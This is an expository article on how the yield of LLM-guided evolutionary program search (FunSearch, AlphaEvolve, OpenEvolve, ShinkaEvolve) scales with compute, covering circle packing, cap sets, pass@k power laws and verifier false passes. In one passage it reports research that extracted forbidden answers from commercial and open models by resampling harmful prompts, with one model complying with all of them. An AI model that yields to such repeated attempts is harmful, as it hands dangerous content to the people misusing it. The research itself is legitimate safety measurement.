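# How discovery yield scales with compute in LLM-guided evolutionary program search

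## How a language model searches for programs, and what counts as compute and as yield

LLM-guided evolutionary program search, or program search for short, is a method for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A large language model (LLM) writes many versions of a program, separate code runs and scores each one, and the better versions go back into the model's prompt to be improved. The idea descends from genetic programming, a decades-old field in which programs mutate and recombine under selection. Researchers in that field had to design the mutations by hand for each problem, whereas an LLM trained on large amounts of human-written code produces plausible changes without that work.

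A proposal is any candidate program the model writes, whether or not it executes. The scorer is the code that grades proposals, and a person usually writes it. Papers also call it the evaluator or verifier. A run is one search from starting program to end, and papers often call independent runs "seeds".

### Four systems

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) introduced FunSearch. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, published code for the system's main components. FunSearch evolves a single short Python function, and it used a small, fast code model called Codey.

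*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., May 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor system. The system can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language, works with the larger general-purpose models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and can optimise several scores at once. Google DeepMind has not released the code.

Asankhaya Sharma's *OpenEvolve* (2025) announced an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve's general architecture. OpenEvolve's project page lists support for most commercial models and for models run locally, so outsiders can vary the model and the budget.

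The company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in September 2025. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) designed it to need far fewer proposals than earlier systems. It filters out near-copies before scoring them and learns during the run which of several language models to call. Other open systems followed, including *CodeEvolve* (2025).

### The running example: 26 circles in a square

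One small geometry problem recurs across this literature. The task is to place 26 circles, which may differ in size, inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. That sum is the score. A solution is a list of 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. It is quick to check that every circle lies inside the square and that the distance between any two centres is at least the sum of their radii.

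Twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid have radii that sum to 2.5, and adding a tiny circle in one of the gaps brings the total to about 2.541. The best published value before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. Novikov and colleagues raised it by about 0.002, to 2.6358, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) lists ShinkaEvolve's packing at 2.63598. The "known best value" of about 2.636 is the best found so far. A valid packing proves that the true maximum is at least its own score, but none of these papers proves that a better packing cannot exist.

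In program search the language model writes a program that outputs the 78 numbers, rather than writing the numbers itself. In the OpenEvolve run that Sharma describes, the starting program put one large circle in the middle with two rings around it, for a sum of about 1.87. By generation 10 the best program used a hexagonal arrangement (2.18), and by generation 100 a staggered grid (2.32), which is still worse than the naive grid above. The final program passed the whole problem to a standard numerical optimiser and reached 2.634. However, Sharma had enlarged the population for a second phase and rewritten the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques, so some of that last jump may come from his hint rather than from additional proposals.

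The best circle-packing programs tend to look like this last one. *EvoAlloc* (2026) includes an example that starts from several layouts, improves each with up to 35,000 steps of simulated annealing (random moves, with fewer bad ones accepted over time), computes the largest radii that the resulting centres permit, and keeps the best packing. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues call this "search mode" in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), a follow-up study with AlphaEvolve. Each proposal is a search procedure with a fixed time allowance, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow model call can then start a search that quickly tries millions of constructions.

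### One turn of the loop

Before the search starts, a person supplies the scorer and a starting program, which can be crude. In FunSearch, the person often also writes a skeleton, fixed code around the one function that may change. For the cap set problem, which asks for the largest collection of vectors over three symbols with no three on a line, the skeleton adds vectors one at a time in order of priority, and the model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. In AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, comments mark the editable parts of a file. These choices determine the search space, which is the set of solutions the search can reach given the problem statement, starting program and scorer.

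Each turn begins by choosing parent programs from the program database, which stores the programs scored so far. Always choosing the best program would soon fill the prompts with variations on a single idea, while choosing at random would ignore the scores. One of ShinkaEvolve's rules balances these extremes by ranking the programs, with rank 1 for the best, and picking the program of rank r with probability proportional to r^(−α). At α = 0 every program has an equal chance, and as α grows, the rule approaches pure hill-climbing from the current best. With three programs and α = 1, the chances are about 55%, 27% and 18%.

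Next the system builds a prompt. FunSearch includes two parent programs, sorted from worse to better and labelled as versions 0 and 1 of the same function, and adds an empty function header for version 2, which the model completes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two parents worked better than one, with diminishing returns beyond two. AlphaEvolve puts more in its prompts, including the current program, earlier programs with their scores, instructions, and any equations or papers the user supplies.

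The model replies with either a complete program or an edit that specifies which lines to find and what to replace them with. ShinkaEvolve can also ask the model to combine two programs. It compares each new piece of code with the programs it already has, and if the similarity passes a threshold such as 0.95, it asks another language model whether the change is meaningful.

Then the scorer runs the proposal. For the circles, it checks that they stay within the boundary and don't overlap, then returns the sum of their radii. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns invalid output. AlphaEvolve can test proposals in stages of increasing difficulty, so that weak ones fail early and use little compute.

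Finally, the surviving program enters the database with its score, and later turns can draw on it. In practice, many turns overlap. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran 15 processes that called the model and 150 that scored programs, and no process had to wait for the others to finish a round.

Most systems split the database into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately, because a population can get stuck when all its programs are variants of one decent solution that no small change improves. FunSearch gives each island a copy of the starting program and draws both parents for a prompt from the same island. Every four hours it wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. ShinkaEvolve instead occasionally moves programs between islands, but never an island's best one. OpenEvolve combines islands with a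 grid defined by features such as code length and keeps the best program in each cell, so a long program and a short one need not compete for the same place.

The depth of a run is the number of successive rounds of improvement, and its breadth is the number of proposals made in parallel in each round. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, write a budget of C model calls as C = T × N, for T rounds of N proposals each. With 512 calls, one extreme is a single round of 512 proposals. This is independent sampling, also called best-of-N, in which no proposal benefits from the score of another. The other extreme is a chain of 512 rounds with one proposal each. A budget can also be divided among separate runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) defines a budget as the number of runs times the iterations in each, and uses "width" to mean the number of runs rather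 than the breadth of a round.

### Ways to count compute

A search budget is the total compute a search may use. The literature measures it in at least six units, so a budget means little without its unit.

- Proposals are the easiest to count, and the usual unit for claims about sample efficiency. The count treats a ten-line function and a three-hundred-line file as equal.
- Model calls differ from proposals in both directions. FunSearch draws several proposals from each prompt. ShinkaEvolve makes additional calls to judge novelty and to summarise what has worked, so 150 scored programs can take more than 150 calls.
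- Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They capture the length of prompts and answers, but a token from a large model takes more arithmetic than one from a small model.
- Effective FLOPs put models of different sizes on one scale by estimating the arithmetic operations behind those tokens. Xing and colleagues charge each call 2 × P × (prompt tokens − cached tokens + output tokens), where P is the number of model parameters active for a token. Cached tokens are prompt text that the hardware has already processed for an earlier call. They matter because proposals that share a parent can share most of a prompt, while an island system rewrites the prompt for every call.
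- Dollars are what an outside user pays, and they include the model provider's pricing decisions. ShinkaEvolve's published circle-packing run made about 12.5 proposals per dollar. With Gemini 2.5 models, Gideoni and colleagues got 25 to 40 out of the same software.
- Scorer CPU time is the compute spent on running the proposals. If every proposal gets 100 seconds on one processor core, 1,000 proposals use about 28 core-hours. AlphaEvolve can afford around 100 compute-hours on a single proposal, so for some problems the scorer may well be the larger bill.

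Elapsed time is separate from total compute. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one problem from analysis with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. The runs with 20 threads beat the best published bound much sooner, but they made more model calls in total to get there. The best number of threads therefore depends on whether time or money is the tighter limit.

### Ways to count yield

Discovery yield is what a search produces with a given budget. The most common measure is the best score reached, such as 2.634 for a circle packing. To compare tasks, Xing and colleagues divide this score by the best published result, so 1.0 means a tie with the record. A naive grid of circles already scores about 0.96 on that scale, so a score of 0.95 on this task is slightly worse than the naive grid. Papers often report the best result from an unstated number of runs, which shows what a lucky run can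 achieve. The average over runs, where a paper gives it, better predicts the result of one more run.

Measuring yield as the share of runs that reach a target accounts directly for luck. In FunSearch's hardest cap set experiment, 4 of 140 runs found the record set of 512 vectors, so a similar new run has roughly a 3% chance of finding it. This share can keep rising after the best score has stopped improving, because a larger budget may help more runs reach a known result without improving on it.

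One measure of yield is the number of problems in a set on which the search beats the best known result. Novikov and colleagues tested more than 50 mathematical problems, and their search beat the best known construction on about 20% and matched it on about 75%. The count depends heavily on the choice of problems, because no amount of compute can improve a construction that is already optimal. Novikov and colleagues think this is likely the case for many of the problems where the search only tied.

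### The same search, steep or flat

The choice of unit can change the apparent answer. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) reports the average best circle-packing score, normalised so that 1.0 is the reference, at four points of a fixed budget. For a method called CostAda the averages were:

| Share of budget spent | Best score so far | Distance from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
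| 25% | 0.9691 | 0.0309 |
| 50% | 0.9873 | 0.0127 |
| 75% | 0.9963 | 0.0037 |
| 100% | 0.9983 | 0.0017 |

Quadrupling the budget raised the score by 3% and shrank the remaining gap about eighteenfold. Both measures are valid, but the gap is arguably more useful for a problem where a record depends on the third decimal place. The last improvement is smaller than the ±0.0021 spread around the final average, so it is weak evidence of continued progress. AdaEvolve, a competing method in the same comparison, scored 0.9722 both after three quarters of the budget and at the end, so it plateaued by either measure.

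The compute axis can mislead in the same way. Xing and colleagues found that larger models performed better at equal numbers of calls. But with the same number of tokens, a call to a model with 14 billion parameters uses 1.75 times as many effective FLOPs as a call to one with 8 billion. When they plotted their results against effective FLOPs instead, most of the larger models' advantage disappeared among models capable of the task.

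A larger budget can go toward more rounds, more proposals per round, more runs, a larger model or longer scoring, and there is no reason to expect yield to keep growing in the same way with each. The ranking of methods can also depend on the budget. On one task in *Evolution or Illusion?*, the search strategy that did worst with a single run did best with forty.

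## Why extra samples help less and less, and what feedback changes

Independent sampling is the easiest search method to analyse, because no proposal depends on any other and a bigger budget changes only the number of tries. Probability theory therefore gives the shape of the yield curve without any experiments.

### Repeated tries at one target

Suppose each proposal independently has the same chance p of reaching some target, such as a packing of 26 circles that scores above 2.635. All N proposals miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The first success takes 1/p proposals on average.

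With p = 1/100, the first success takes 100 proposals on average, but a search with a budget of 100 succeeds only 63% of the time. A budget of 200 raises this to 87%, and 300 to 95%. The first hundred proposals therefore add 63 percentage points, the second hundred add 23, and the third hundred add fewer than 9. While N is much smaller than 1/p, however, the formula is close to N × p, so doubling the budget roughly doubles the chance of success. The same search can therefore look linear in a study of 1 to 10 proposals and flat in a study of 300 to 1,000.

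The formula also applies to whole runs. FunSearch found 4 record cap sets in 140 runs. At that rate, a new batch of 35 runs would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, and a batch of 140 would have about a 98% chance.

A search with no successes gives only an upper bound on p, the chance that one sample succeeds. After N failures in a row, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/N, so 10,000 failures rule out anything better than about 1 in 3,300 at that level. That result is consistent with a p of 1 in 100,000 and also with a p of zero. A hundred times more compute would almost certainly produce a success in the first case, but no amount of compute would in the second, where the search space excludes the target or nothing better exists.

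### The best of N scores

Most program search tasks return a graded score, so the result that matters is the best of N scores. How high it gets depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. The table gives the expected best of N for three textbook distributions. The normal column is in standard deviations above the mean, the bounded distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and the heavy-tailed distribution has a 1/x² chance of exceeding x.

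| Independent draws | Normal | Bounded | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.990 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.9999 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.999999 | 1,772 |

Under the normal distribution, the first hundredfold increase in draws in the table raises the best score by about 1.3 standard deviations, and the next raises it by about 1.0. The best of N draws grows roughly as √(2 ln N), and reaching six standard deviations takes about a billion draws. The bounded score barely changes, although its distance from the limit shrinks a hundredfold with each row. The heavy-tailed score grows tenfold per row and never flattens.

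The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reviews, concerns the largest of N independent draws from almost any distribution. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as N grows, the shape must be Weibull (for tails that end at a limit), Gumbel (for thin tails like the normal) or Fréchet (for heavy tails). The theorem describes the limit of large N, but the approximation can be good at moderate N. In *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), the highest reward among N language-model responses is close to the Gumbel prediction from N = 32 onwards.

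Circle packing has a ceiling, so its tail must eventually be of the bounded kind, but convergence can still be slow. A good packing requires 78 numbers to be right at once, compared with one in the uniform example. If someone drew all the coordinates and radii at random, the chance of landing within a small gap of the best packing would shrink roughly as the 78th power of the gap. The expected gap would then shrink only as N^(−1/78), so ten times as many draws would close about 3% of it. A language model that writes an optimiser draws from a very different distribution, in which a fair share of the working programs may land near the best known value. The tail therefore depends on the problem, model, prompt and starting program together, and changing any of these can help more than a great many extra draws.

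The shape of the tail, which statisticians summarise with a parameter ξ, is hard to measure. ξ is negative for bounded tails, zero for exponential ones and positive for heavy ones. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of the usual estimate of ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above a high threshold. With 100 such scores and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is 0.1, so estimates of −0.15 and +0.15 would both be unremarkable, even though the first implies that scores have a maximum and the second that they can grow without limit. If the threshold is the top 5%, collecting those 100 scores takes 2,000 proposals. The formula also assumes independent draws, which program search does not produce.

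### Many problems of unequal difficulty

When a search runs on a list of problems, its yield is the number it solves. Suppose there are 60 problems whose chances of success per try are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to one in a million, with ten problems between 1 and 1/10, ten between 1/10 and 1/100, and so on. With N tries per problem, the search solves most problems whose chance exceeds 1/N and few of the others. The expected number solved is 22.5 at 100 tries, 32.5 at 1,000 and 42.5 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in samples solves ten more problems, so the number of samples needed per new solution rises about tenfold each time.

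Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured such curves in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem on maths and programming benchmarks and recorded coverage, the fraction of problems with at least one correct answer. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, coverage for the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, coverage for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

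Most of their curves fit the form c = exp(a × k^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants. Coverage therefore rises towards 100% as k grows. A curve of this form through the two Gemma-2B figures has a ≈ −8.5 and b ≈ −0.13. On this curve, coverage is about 0.2% at 10 attempts, 0.9% at 100 and 2.9% at 1,000, so successive tenfold increases in attempts, starting from one, multiply coverage by about 9, 5, 3.3 and 2.5.

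The fit was loose on formal proofs, and the eight Pythia models solved nothing on CodeContests even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family have similar curves, shifted sideways on the logarithmic sample axis. Within a family, switching to a stronger model therefore has much the same effect as multiplying the number of samples by a constant.

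A power law is odd here, because the failure chance on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and hence much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this exponential decline on each individual problem. They tested Pythia models on 128 maths problems, and used 159 harmful prompts to try to extract forbidden answers from commercial and open models. The average failure rate falls more slowly because, at large k, almost all the remaining failures come from the few problems with tiny success chances.

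Under mild conditions, the fraction of problems still unsolved after k attempts provably follows a power law k^(−b) for large k exactly when the density of per-attempt success chances p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short argument for this. The unsolved fraction is the average of (1 − p)^k over all problems. For large k, this term is close to zero for any problem with p far above 1/k, so almost all of the average comes from problems with p between zero and roughly 1/k. A density of p^(b−1) puts a share of problems proportional to k^(−b) in that range. Ten times as many attempts therefore cut the unsolved fraction tenfold if b = 1, but only halve it if b = 0.3. If b is 1 or less, the average of 1/p over the set is also infinite, even though each problem has a finite expected number of attempts. A forecast of the average number of attempts per discovery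 is then unstable, because it depends on how many of the hardest problems the budget happens to reach.

Failure rates don't follow a power law when a problem set lacks a tail of very hard problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with every harmful prompt within the allowed attempts, and its failure curve fell faster than any power law. The curve in the 60-problem example eventually does the same, because every problem in it has at least a one-in-a-million chance of being solved per attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that many benchmarks have such a tail because their designers deliberately pick a spread of difficulties, and because researchers take more interest in results that look like power laws. Both conjectures apply to lists of open maths problems, which people also choose by hand.

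Later work has been cautious about extending these curves. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) forecasts success at many attempts from a few by fitting a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to the success chances. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that any such forecast is limited because n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the difficulty distribution (the averages of p, p², up to pⁿ, where p is a problem's success chance), however many problems the benchmark contains. With 100 attempts per problem, for example, a problem with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt shows no success 99% of the time, so it looks the same as an impossible one. At 100,000 attempts, the search would almost certainly solve the first problem but never the second. For the same reason, the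 Gemma-2B curve's estimate of about 14% at 100,000 attempts depends as much on the assumed formula as on the data.

### When wrong answers pass the check

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, even if the correct one hasn't been identified. On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues picked final answers by majority vote and by a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. If its scorer is right, program search can select good programs far more reliably, because the scorer runs the code.

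A check that sometimes passes wrong answers limits yield. If each sample is correct with probability p, is wrong but passes with probability f, and otherwise fails, then a system that stops at the first pass returns a correct answer at most p/(p + f) of the time. With p = 1% and f = 0.5%, that limit is 67%, and 300 samples already reach 66%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two sets of simple programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original unit tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of false passes, meaning wrong programs among those accepted, and several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o at any budget. The share of false passes also grew with the number of attempts, because easy tasks are solved early and the hard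 tasks that remain are more likely to produce them. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free compute. When a false pass did less harm, the best number was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, because their false passes accumulated more slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why models differ in this way.

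Because program search picks the highest-scoring answer, drawing more samples can lower the success rate instead of just leaving it flat. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the upper tails of the scores of correct and incorrect answers. In a made-up example, half of all answers are correct, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. One random answer is correct 50% of the time, and the better-scoring of two is correct about 59% of the time. Among 10,000 answers, the best incorrect one scores above 7 and the best correct one under 5, so the winner is nearly always wrong. Even where the correct tail dominates, Yano and colleagues find that success can approach its limit at a polynomial rate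 rather than an exponential one. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because best-of-N depends only on the average quality of the answers at each score rank. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves this and shows that a single pool of samples, with the true quality of each known, is enough to trace the curve for every smaller budget.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often, which seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. The two findings can both hold if the newer one refers to the share of wrong answers that pass. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and its errors pass 30% of the time, about 3% of its passing answers are wrong, compared with 13% for a weak model that is right 40% of the time and whose errors pass only 10% of the time.

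How much of this applies depends on the task. A circle packing can be checked exactly, much like a proof, so false passes don't accumulate. A scorer that tries a heuristic on a few sample inputs is more like a set of unit tests, which can give false passes.

### What keeping improvements changes

Brown and colleagues ran each attempt in isolation and suggested that access to earlier attempts might help. Program search is built around that access, and simple arithmetic shows why it could matter so much.

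Suppose a discovery needs three improvements to the starting program, and a proposal has a 1/100 chance of making each one. Independent sampling has to get all three in a single proposal, which has a chance of (1/100)^3, so it needs about 1,000,000 proposals on average. A search that keeps each improvement and builds on it needs about 100 proposals per improvement, or 300 in total. In general, finding m improvements that each have chance q takes (1/q)^m proposals with independent sampling and m/q with selection. Going from three improvements to four increases the advantage of selection from about 3,300-fold to 250,000-fold.

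The figure of 300 proposals assumes that every intermediate step raises the score. If the first improvement doesn't change the score, selection won't favor that program over thousands of others. The first two improvements then have to arrive together, which takes 10,000 proposals, and the third takes another 100. If only the complete set of three raises the score, the search again needs 1,000,000 proposals. Islands and feature grids help a little because they sometimes keep a program that isn't the best, but the scorer matters more. The sum of radii rewards a gain in the fourth decimal place, whereas a scorer that returned only "record" or "no record" would give the search almost nothing to select on until it had already succeeded.

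The chance of success at each step also has to hold up as the program gets better, and there is little reason to expect that it will. If the three steps have chances of 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, they take 11,100 proposals on average, 90% of them on the last step. That is still far fewer than the billion that one-shot sampling would need. But if the pattern continued, each further improvement would take about ten times as many proposals as the previous one, and yield would again grow with the logarithm of compute, even though selection had greatly reduced the number of proposals needed.

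Results in *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggest the same thing. The system extends OpenEvolve by asking the model for several different programs in one call. On the 26-circle packing problem, with three programs per call, it took 229 programs on average to reach a score of 2.63 and another 140 to reach 2.635.

The figure of 1,000,000 also assumes that the three improvements occur independently, which can overstate the advantage of selection. A language model may produce all three together. For example, a model trained on text about packing problems can write a sensible layout, an optimiser and random restarts in a single reply. If one reply in 1,000 contains all three, independent sampling needs 1,000 proposals, against 300 with selection. If one in 100 does, independent sampling needs only 100. Feedback therefore helps most when the model is unlikely to produce the whole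 answer in one reply, which may be part of why Gideoni and colleagues found simple baselines competitive with code evolution.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

Extra hardware cannot eliminate the time spent waiting for feedback. Two steps are dependent if nobody can write the second until the scorer has run the first. A chain of D dependent steps needs at least D rounds, because proposals within a round can't use one another's scores.

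With B proposals per round and a chance q that each one makes the next step, a round succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^B. The search then needs D/(1 − (1 − q)^B) rounds on average. For the three-step example with q = 1/100:

| Proposals per round | Average rounds | Average total proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 31 | 314 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 473 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 30,000 |

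Up to a breadth of 10, running proposals in parallel adds little to the total number needed. At 10, the search finishes almost ten times sooner with 5% more proposals, and at 100 it finishes about 63 times sooner with 58% more. Beyond that, additional proposals mostly duplicate a success already found in the same round. The largest possible speed-up is 1/q, here 100, so parallel proposals can speed up rare steps more than common ones.

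If steps are not strictly dependent, a search can get around the limit by making several of them in one proposal. A round of 10,000 proposals has a 63% chance of containing one that makes two steps at once. Each further step added to the same proposal requires about 100 times as many proposals per round, the same growth as in one-shot sampling. Running separate chains in parallel is no more efficient. Out of a million chains that each make one proposal per round, about one would finish in three rounds.

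In practice, extra proposals help less than the formula predicts. Yang and colleagues looked at 495 calls that each returned seven circle-packing programs. The first program was an improvement in 9.1% of calls, and at least one of the seven was an improvement in 32.7%. Seven independent tries, each with a 9.1% chance of success, would have produced an improvement in 49% of calls. Some of the shortfall may come from similar programs within a set, and some from parents that were much harder to improve than others, for which seven tries are hardly better than one.

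The same experiments show that generating more programs per call reduces waiting but increases total work. With three programs per call, the search reached 2.635 after an average of 369 programs, or roughly 123 calls. With seven, it took 567 programs but only about 81 calls, so 54% more programs cut the number of calls by about a third. A version that adjusted the number of programs per call during the search needed only 212 programs. It raised the number after three consecutive calls without an update to its database and lowered it after three consecutive calls that each produced one. This rule makes sense because breadth wastes work while improvements are common but wastes almost none once they are rare. Xing and colleagues have since fitted a formula to the balance between depth and breadth.

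A search cannot finish faster than its chain of dependent steps allows, however the work is scheduled. If each model call and its scoring take ten minutes, 500 dependent steps take about three and a half days on any number of machines. Only faster calls, faster scoring or larger steps would shorten that.

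## How many programs each system generated and what it found

The formulas for repeated tries require a success rate, which few papers on program search report. Most give a single best score and roughly how many programs it took to reach it. The main exception is FunSearch, whose developers repeated their searches and published the share that succeeded.

### FunSearch: around a million samples

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their results took on the order of a million samples in total. They could generate so many because they chose a fast model over a slower, better one, and because running the programs took little compute. Only the 15 processes that called the model needed specialised AI chips, while the 150 that scored programs ran on five ordinary CPU servers.

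It is unclear whether the million samples cover one run or a whole set of runs. The difference matters a great deal for the hardest problem, the search for a cap set of 512 vectors, in which 4 of 140 runs succeeded. If each run used a million samples, the search used 140 million in total, or 35 million per success. If the million covers all 140 runs, each run used about 7,000 samples and the search used 250,000 per success. Novikov and colleagues later put FunSearch's use at "millions" of samples, which fits a million per run better but doesn't settle the question.

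Eight dimensions over three symbols give 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are around 3^1,600 candidate sets. Mathematicians know the true maximum size only up to six dimensions. FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors, which beat the previous record. Only four runs succeeded, so the 95% interval around the 2.9% success rate runs from about 0.8% to 7%. Someone repeating the experiment might need 10 to 90 runs for an even chance of one success.

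On other problems the same system was far more reliable:

| What counts as success | Share of FunSearch runs |
|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 vectors in 8 dimensions | 4 of 140 |
| Full-size admissible set with 12 coordinates, 7 of them non-zero | 60% |
| Any improvement on the cap set capacity bound through admissible sets | 100% |
| Better bin packing than the standard rules | 100% |

An admissible set is a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. Such recipes give lower bounds on the cap set capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. The full-size set in the second row has 792 vectors and raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

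At a success rate of 60%, five independent runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. At 2.9%, the same chance takes about 160 runs. The choice of problem alone can change the number of runs needed for a reliable discovery more than thirtyfold, with the same method and model. The definition of success also matters, because a run can beat the baseline by a large or small margin. In bin packing, the task is to put arriving items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, and the baseline was two simple rules, including "use the fullest bin that still has room". On one set of 100,000 items, FunSearch's best rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for that simple rule. On the smallest standard benchmark, the figures were 5.30% and 5.81%.

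The largest gain on the capacity bound came after the researchers read the winning program and noticed that it handled the 12 coordinates in four groups of three. Rotating the three coordinates within any one group leaves the admissible set unchanged. The researchers then restricted the search to sets with that kind of symmetry, a much smaller space, and FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2202. The first search had added 0.0004 and the restricted one added 0.0018. The best known upper bound is 2.756, so the two searches together closed about 0.4% of the gap between the bounds.

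### AlphaEvolve: thousands of samples

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis called this drop "remarkable and unexpected" and wrote that it would be good to understand how the team achieved it. He considered most of the other differences between the two systems ordinary progress from one generation of software to the next.

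The white paper doesn't isolate why AlphaEvolve needed fewer samples than FunSearch. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, puts more context into its prompts, edits longer programs and can spend much longer scoring each one. FunSearch needed scoring to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve allows around 100 compute-hours per program, about 300 times as much. AlphaEvolve's programs can themselves be search procedures, and may therefore do some of the searching that FunSearch did by sampling. In that case, the number of samples fell by much more than total compute did.

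To make "thousands" a usable number, Davis also asked how much human time each result took, how many attempts the team made with different settings, and how much compute they used, for failures as well as successes. The system has many optional features, and finding the right settings for a problem can take an unknown amount of experimentation. If a team tries ten configurations with 3,000 samples each and publishes the one that worked, the discovery took 30,000 samples, although the successful run used only 3,000.

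The team also did not publish the full list of problems it tried. The search matched the best known results on 75% of the "more than 50" problems and improved on them in 20%, which leaves roughly 5% where it fell short. To "avoid clutter", the team published the statements of only the problems it improved. Davis counted 13 of these, seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. Thirteen is 20% of 65, so the total could well be in the sixties. Without the full list, outsiders could not tell whether the team had tried, for example, the kissing problem in just one dimension or in twenty different ones.

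The kissing problem asks how many unit spheres can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. The best known upper bound is 868, so the extra sphere closed 0.36% of the gap between the old record and the bound. Davis, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, doubted that the result is exciting but noted that mathematicians have sometimes been excited by much smaller gains.

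He had more specific doubts about the matrix multiplication results, in which the system improved 14 algorithms. The best-known of these multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Some of those 48 involve complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so by his count the algorithm needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices. It is still a new result for complex matrices, but a tally of "problems improved" counts it the same as any other.

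Counting has the opposite problem with the engineering results. Davis lists a 0.7% gain in the use of Google's data centres and a 1% cut in the training time of a Gemini model. Both gains are small, but they apply to computations that Google runs constantly, and he found them impressive.

### Results on 67 problems and 400 games

Georgiev and colleagues answered part of the criticism in a follow-up that covers 67 problems and reports the cases where AlphaEvolve failed to match the literature, including problems the team tried only briefly. The system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours.

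The share of improvements can't be compared directly with the earlier 20%, because the new list deliberately includes problems that mathematicians had already solved, where a search can at best match the known answer. Some improvements also affect only lower-order terms. A Kakeya set over a finite field contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found new constructions in three, four and five dimensions, but the two leading terms in the formula for their size match those of earlier constructions. Georgiev and colleagues think the system excels at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. If so, the yield of a large set of problems depends partly on how many neglected ones it contains.

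Results also improved significantly when one experiment covered a family of related problems, such as the same geometric question for several numbers of points and several dimensions, because a procedure that works well on one problem is a good start for the next. Counting proposals per problem is misleading in these experiments because every proposal serves the whole family.

In one experiment, a short hint in the prompt led AlphaEvolve to better constructions. The task was to find a small Nikodym set in a plane over a finite field with q elements, which is a set such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. For values of q that are perfect squares, the literature contains sets that leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q. Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment,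 telling the system that the better size was possible but not how to reach it. AlphaEvolve immediately found constructions of the better type and eventually matched the literature. For q = 10,201, the plane has about 104 million points, and the hint raised the number left out from the order of 100,000 to the order of a million.

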